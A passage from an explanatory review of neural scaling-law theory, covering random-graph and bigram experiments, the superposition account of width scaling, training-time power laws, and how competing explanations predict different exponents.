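| Random, 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges | None | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges | None | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Scale-free, 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges | In the number of neighbours | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In a scale-free graph, a few nodes have very many neighbours, and the share of nodes with k neighbours falls as a power of k. Putting this power law into the data changed the exponents much less than changing the graph's size did, and it made the fit for parameters slightly worse.

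### What counting predicts

A power law in the amount of data is not mysterious in itself, because sampling noise produces one. Suppose someone estimates the probabilities of V outcomes by counting how often each occurs in D observations. For an outcome with true probability $\pi_a$, the estimate $\hat\pi_a$ has variance $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)/D$. Near the true probabilities, the cross-entropy grows with the square of the error, so the average loss above the floor is

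$$\sum_a \frac{\text{variance of }\hat\pi_a}{2\pi_a} = \sum_a \frac{1-\pi_a}{2D} = \frac{V-1}{2D}$$

For a coin with an unknown bias, V is 2, and 100 tosses leave an excess loss of about 0.005.

On a graph, the learner has to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each node. A rare node supplies fewer observations, but its errors also count for less in the average loss, and the two effects cancel. With n nodes and M edges, the total is

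$$L(D) \approx E + \frac{B}{D}, \qquad B = \frac{2M-n}{2}$$

where E is the irreducible loss. For the main graph, B is about 49,000, so ten million steps of the walk would leave an excess loss of about 0.005. The exponent is 1 for every graph. This is the same 1/D behaviour that Bahri and colleagues had found in small networks with plenty of data.

The transformers did not match this baseline, with a data exponent below 1 on the main graph and above 1 on the largest. The exponent above 1 may hold only over the range the group measured, since they found that fitted values were generally sensitive to that range. They also had to search more carefully for good training settings on the random graphs than on natural language. Counting involves no network, so it gives no reason to expect the loss to follow a power law in the number of parameters.

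One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a power-law loss requires power-law data, but it doesn't show that power laws in text have no influence on the exponent for language. A theorist who concluded that would be assuming that transformers scale for the same reason on random graphs and text because the loss curves have the same form. Cagnetta and colleagues successfully predicted two data exponents from correlations in text, which is compatible with the random-graph results. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that power laws develop in a network's internal activity even if the data have none, but they did not measure this.

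They argue that the manifold account does not apply to their experiments because discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. This argument is slightly hasty, because Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of a language model's hidden activations, not of its tokens, and someone could make the same measurement in a transformer trained on walks.

### From language down to word pairs

The same group also started from language and simplified it in stages. Their simplest version was a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in FineWeb-edu, a large collection of web text, and discarded pairs that occurred five times or fewer. The text this model generates is a random walk on a graph with about 50,000 nodes and 33 million edges, where some edges are much more likely than others. For the stages in between, they trained transformers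 with one or two layers on FineWeb-edu and used them to generate text.

They then trained two-layer transformers on each kind of text with the same settings:

| Training text | Estimated floor | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| FineWeb-edu itself | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

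The floor falls as the text becomes more like real language, because context helps more in predicting the next token. The group describes a steady fall in α_N as the text becomes more complex. In these matched runs, though, nearly all of the fall occurs between text from the bigram model and text from the one-layer transformer, and α_N is the same for the two-layer transformer's text as for real text. Text from a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because the two-layer networks trained on it could not capture the difference.

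This is good evidence that the data affect the exponent, since α_N roughly halved while the network and training procedure stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of power laws, because bigram text has them too, with token frequencies as unequal as those of real text. The α_N of 0.98 for bigram text is also close to the 1.03 for the main random graph, which has no power law.

All of these exponents come from fits that include the floor, and leaving it out would have made the comparison invalid. Suppose the loss is $2.6 + 1/x$, so the floor is 2.6 and the true exponent is 1. Between x = 1 and x = 10, the loss falls from 3.6 to 2.7, and a straight line through the raw losses on logarithmic axes has a slope of only −0.12. Between x = 10 and x = 100, the slope is about −0.015. Fitting without the floor would therefore give a tiny exponent that depended mostly on the range of x measured.

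Even with a floor, a single exponent may not describe every model size. The group reanalyzed the language-model losses that Jordan Hoffmann and others had published in 2022. Fitting one formula to all model sizes gave an α_D of 0.37. Fitting each model size separately gave values from about 0.3 to 0.6 and a much smaller error. A theory that predicts one data exponent for language could therefore match some of these model sizes and miss others.

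### More features than dimensions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace the power law to a network's width, m, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. A language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, but its width is at most a few thousand. In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the model must either ignore most features or let their directions overlap.

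Their toy model resembles the one in which Henighan and colleagues found double descent. Each input x has n features. Feature i is active with probability $p_i$, and when it is active it takes a random value between 0 and 2. The network assigns the feature a direction $w_i$ in m dimensions and has to recover every feature from the sum of the active directions:

$$h = \sum_j x_j w_j, \qquad y_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

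where $b_i$ is an adjustable offset and the loss is the squared difference between y and x.

Under weak superposition, the m most frequent features each get a perpendicular direction and the network ignores the rest. An ignored feature adds its squared value to the loss whenever it is active, which averages 4/3, so

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i$$

The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the features the network hasn't learned. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+a)}$, the loss falls as $m^{-a}$. This is the skills account with dimensions in place of skills, and it gives a power law only if the frequencies follow one.

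Under strong superposition, every feature i has a vector $w_i$ with length close to 1. When feature j is active, it produces an unwanted signal of $x_j(w_i \cdot w_j)$ at each other feature i. The loss therefore depends on the squared overlaps $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$.

Geometry sets a limit on how small these can be. Take n directions of length 1 and form the matrix $\sum_i w_i w_i^{\top}$, which has m eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to n, so their squares add up to at least n²/m, the value they reach when all are equal. The sum of squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squared overlaps over all pairs, including each direction paired with itself. Removing those n self-pairs and averaging over the rest gives

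$$\text{average squared overlap} \;\ge\; \frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} \approx \frac{1}{m}$$

when n is much larger than m. Three directions in a plane, for example, must have an average squared overlap of at least 1/4, and they reach it when they are 120° apart. With a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03. Doubling the width halves its square, and so should halve the loss. The feature frequencies do not appear in the formula.

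Power laws in the data matter again if they are steep enough. At most about m²/2 directions can all have equally small overlaps, and the network has to squeeze any remaining features closer together. If those rare features dominate the loss, it falls as $m^{-2a}$. In experiments, the width exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2a. This is odd for a sum of two terms, because the term that falls more slowly should dominate as m grows, leaving the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are steep, training gives the common features so much room that mainly the rare ones contribute to the loss. However, they have not solved the toy model and can't predict where one behaviour changes to the other. When they repeated the experiment with networks wide enough to give nearly every feature a small overlap, the exponent stayed near 1 for a below 0.5 and rose more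 slowly than 2a above that.

### Weight decay as a control

The group used weight decay to vary superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's direction towards zero, and only features that reduce the loss enough keep a nonzero length. The group's version also allows a negative setting, which pushes each direction towards a length of 1 so that even rare features are represented. The lengths clustered near 0 or 1, which made represented features easy to count. The share of features represented was close to m/n with a suitable positive setting and close to 100% with a negative one.

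They then trained networks on 10,240 features, with widths from 8 to 1,024 and three distributions of feature frequencies:

| Feature frequencies | Weak superposition | Width exponent under strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Fall exponentially with rank | Not a power law | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Fall as the power −1.2 of rank | Power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fall in a straight line with rank | Not a power law | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

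The losses were also lower under strong superposition. Changing the average number of active features multiplied the loss by a constant but did not change the exponent.

This is convincing as a control-parameter test inside a toy model. With the data held fixed, changing one setting changed the representation, and the loss changed as the geometry requires. The exponent was also near 1 for very different frequency distributions, so it doesn't depend on choosing a convenient one. For two of the three distributions, the group left the two smallest widths out of the fit under strong superposition because the curve was not yet straight there.

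### Overlaps in language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from its row in the model's output matrix.

No row had a length near zero, so the models represent every token even though they have far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although the measurements were too noisy for the group to fit a line. They then measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

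$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \text{constant}$$

with the same C and width exponent $\alpha_m$ for every model, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text. The fit gave $\alpha_m$ = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. For the models that Jordan Hoffmann and others trained, they inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published exponent for parameters.

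The measured losses lie close to straight lines when plotted against 1/m, which weak superposition would not have predicted. Token frequencies fall roughly as one over rank, which corresponds to a = 0, so under weak superposition the total frequency of the ignored tokens would fall only with the logarithm of the width.

The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. An untrained output matrix would probably pass the same test. The result shows that training does not bunch the tokens together enough to break the 1/m relation, but it does not show that the overlaps cause the loss. The argument connecting the overlaps to the loss also leaves out most of the model. It assumes that the transformer's layers have already produced exactly the right token's direction, then calculates how much the overlaps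 with other tokens add to the cross-entropy.

Depth is another difficulty, because engineers usually make wider models deeper as well, so the effect of width in these families is mixed with the effect of adding layers. Liu and colleagues accept that the layers must contribute some of the loss, and suppose that engineers have chosen depths that keep this contribution roughly proportional to the loss from overlaps. The total loss would then still fall roughly as 1/m, but it might also do so if overlaps contributed little to it.

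They also did not change the amount of superposition in a language model. They point to an existing architecture, nGPT, which keeps its weight vectors at a length of 1 and trains faster, as their toy model would suggest. But nGPT also constrains the model's hidden states, so its faster training could have other causes. A cleaner test would push only the output directions of a small language model towards equal lengths, at several widths, and check whether the loss changes as it did in the toy model.

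*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that superposition persists as models grow. Dravid and colleagues studied the same four families and matched individual units that respond alike in independently trained models. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Matched units became more selective in larger models, while a growing population of other units remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern with a model that assumes both superposition and power-law feature importance, so we can't use their results to determine which of the two is responsible for how the loss scales.

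### Superposition during training

The loss also falls as a power of training time in many runs. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher. Feature $i$ again appears in the input with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and the teacher multiplies it by $i^{-b}$, so later features matter less.

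Without superposition, the student learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to the feature's frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the first $t^{1/(1+a)}$ features. Adding up the errors on the rest gives

$$L(t) \propto t^{-(a+2b)/(1+a)}$$

With b = 0, the exponent is a/(1+a), the same as the skills account gives for data. Experiments matched the formula closely.

The group then used a random projection to compress 1,024 features into fewer dimensions. In the middle of training, the exponent was now about 1 for every combination of frequencies and importances they tried. For a = 0.1 and b = 0, this is more than ten times the 0.09 that the formula without superposition gives. The errors of individual features now fell together instead of one after another, which the group attributes to the projection mixing common and rare features in every dimension.

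The two sets of runs differed in more than compression. The compressed student also had a ReLU and an adjustable offset at its output, and the uncompressed one had neither. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and offset, and that a linear version of the compressed student doesn't account for it. Training an uncompressed student with both additions would show how much of the change comes from superposition. The group calls the origin of the 1/t law mostly elusive.

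Their theory also contains another way to get the same exponent. Suppose there is no superposition, all features matter equally, and the frequencies fall exponentially, as $e^{-ki}$. By time t the student has learned the features with frequencies above about 1/t, and the frequencies of all the others add up to something proportional to 1/t. A training curve that falls as 1/t could therefore come from a network with superposition and almost any feature frequencies, or from one without superposition whose frequencies fall exponentially. (The latter is also a power law without a power law in the data.)

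It is unclear how far this applies to language models. When a model sees each piece of text only once, training steps and data grow together, so a 1/t law would suggest an α_D near 1, but the fits to Jordan Hoffmann's data gave about 0.4. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues describe the middle of a single run and the fits use the final losses of many runs. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the toy model's time exponent carries over.

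### Architecture and optimizer

Simon and colleagues suggest that the architecture and the optimizer may also affect the exponents, citing the random-graph paper and another 2026 paper, by Liu and others.

The random-graph experiments give a reason to suspect that the optimizer is what limits small models. A list of the main graph's edges takes about 1.4 million bits, since each of the 53,292 edges has two ends and naming a node takes 13 bits. The narrowest transformers that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on graphs have 128 dimensions, so the embedding table for 8,192 nodes has about a million numbers. Even a small network therefore seems to have room for the graph. If it still does worse than a large one, the reason is probably that gradient descent doesn't find a good enough solution in the available steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that with the best possible optimizer for each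 model size, the power law in parameters might disappear.

Their results on FineWeb-edu also changed with the training setup. Two-layer transformers had an α_N of 0.35 with the standard rules for initial weights and learning rates, and 0.50 with μP, the rules that let engineers reuse a learning rate at different widths. For four-layer transformers, the values were 0.39 and 0.51, so doubling the depth changed α_N less than switching to μP did. But the μP runs also used contexts half as long and batches with about a fifth as many sequences, so μP may not explain the whole increase. The group calls its evidence preliminary.

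Those two-layer runs reproduced other features of large-scale results. Kaplan and others had found that model size should grow much faster than data as compute increases, whereas Jordan Hoffmann and others had found that the two should grow about equally. Using the same small transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues came close to Kaplan's result when they excluded embedding parameters from the count and close to Hoffmann's when they included them. Part of the apparent disagreement about how networks scale can thus come from how parameters are counted.

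### Three explanations for an exponent of one third

The manifold, skills and superposition accounts can all produce a model-size exponent α_N of 1/3. A 12-dimensional manifold gives α_N = 4/12 = 1/3. Skills with frequencies proportional to $k^{-4/3}$ have a = 1/3, which gives the same α_N. In the superposition account, loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. This becomes $N^{-1/3}$ if the number of parameters N grows as m³, as it does when engineers increase depth in proportion to width. In all three cases, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss above the floor to 46% of its previous value. The exponent of 1/3 is close to the published values of 0.34 and 0.35.

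(The growth as m³ is a convenient idealization. Liu and colleagues found that N grows roughly as m^2.5 in real model families. An exact 1/m loss would then give an exponent of 0.40, somewhat above the published values.)

The accounts stop agreeing when someone changes the data or the shape of the network. This table gives the α_N that each one predicts after a change:

| Change | Manifold with 12 dimensions | Skills with a = 1/3 | Overlaps with loss ∝ 1/m |
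|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten the frequencies so that a = 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Raise the data's dimension to 24 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Add layers at fixed width | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Widen at fixed depth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The predictions for data assume that an experimenter can change the frequencies and the dimension independently. This is possible with artificial data, such as the parity problems of Michaud and colleagues or the teacher networks of Sharma and Kaplan, but harder with text. An experimenter could give every common word several interchangeable spellings and pick one at random each time the word appears. That would flatten the token frequencies and raise the floor by a known amount, but the frequencies of the underlying skills might not change.

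The predictions for depth and width assume that the manifold and skills accounts count all parameters equally, regardless of where they are in the network. The overlap account predicts an exponent of zero for added layers, but only for the part of the loss it explains. Extra layers could still reduce errors from processing the context. Liu and colleagues expect these errors to become more important in models above about 70 billion parameters, where engineers seem to have mostly added depth.

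Barkeshli and colleagues have already come close to running the test of width at fixed depth. Their two-layer transformers with the standard rules had widths from 64 to 2,048, a 32-fold range. If each layer has the usual 12m² parameters, the total including embeddings grew about 61-fold, which is slower than m² because the embedding table is proportional to m and makes up most of a small model. A 1/m loss would then give an average exponent of about 0.84, but they measured 0.35.

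That counts against the idea that overlaps between tokens dominate the loss in these networks, and it is closer to what the manifold and skills accounts would predict. The result isn't decisive, because each fit used only six widths and the exponent rose to 0.50 under μP. A defender of the superposition account could also argue that a two-layer network is limited mainly by how well it processes context, which improves with width at a different rate. Repeating the experiment with a dozen layers and well-tuned training at every width would answer much of that objection.

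In the same group's bigram experiments, simplifying the text roughly doubled α_N with no change to the network, which further complicates the search for a single cause. Simon and colleagues see the regularity of the loss as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists, and they cite the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress towards predicting exponents in advance. But in 2026 they still judge that the cause of the power law and of its particular exponents is unknown, and that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.
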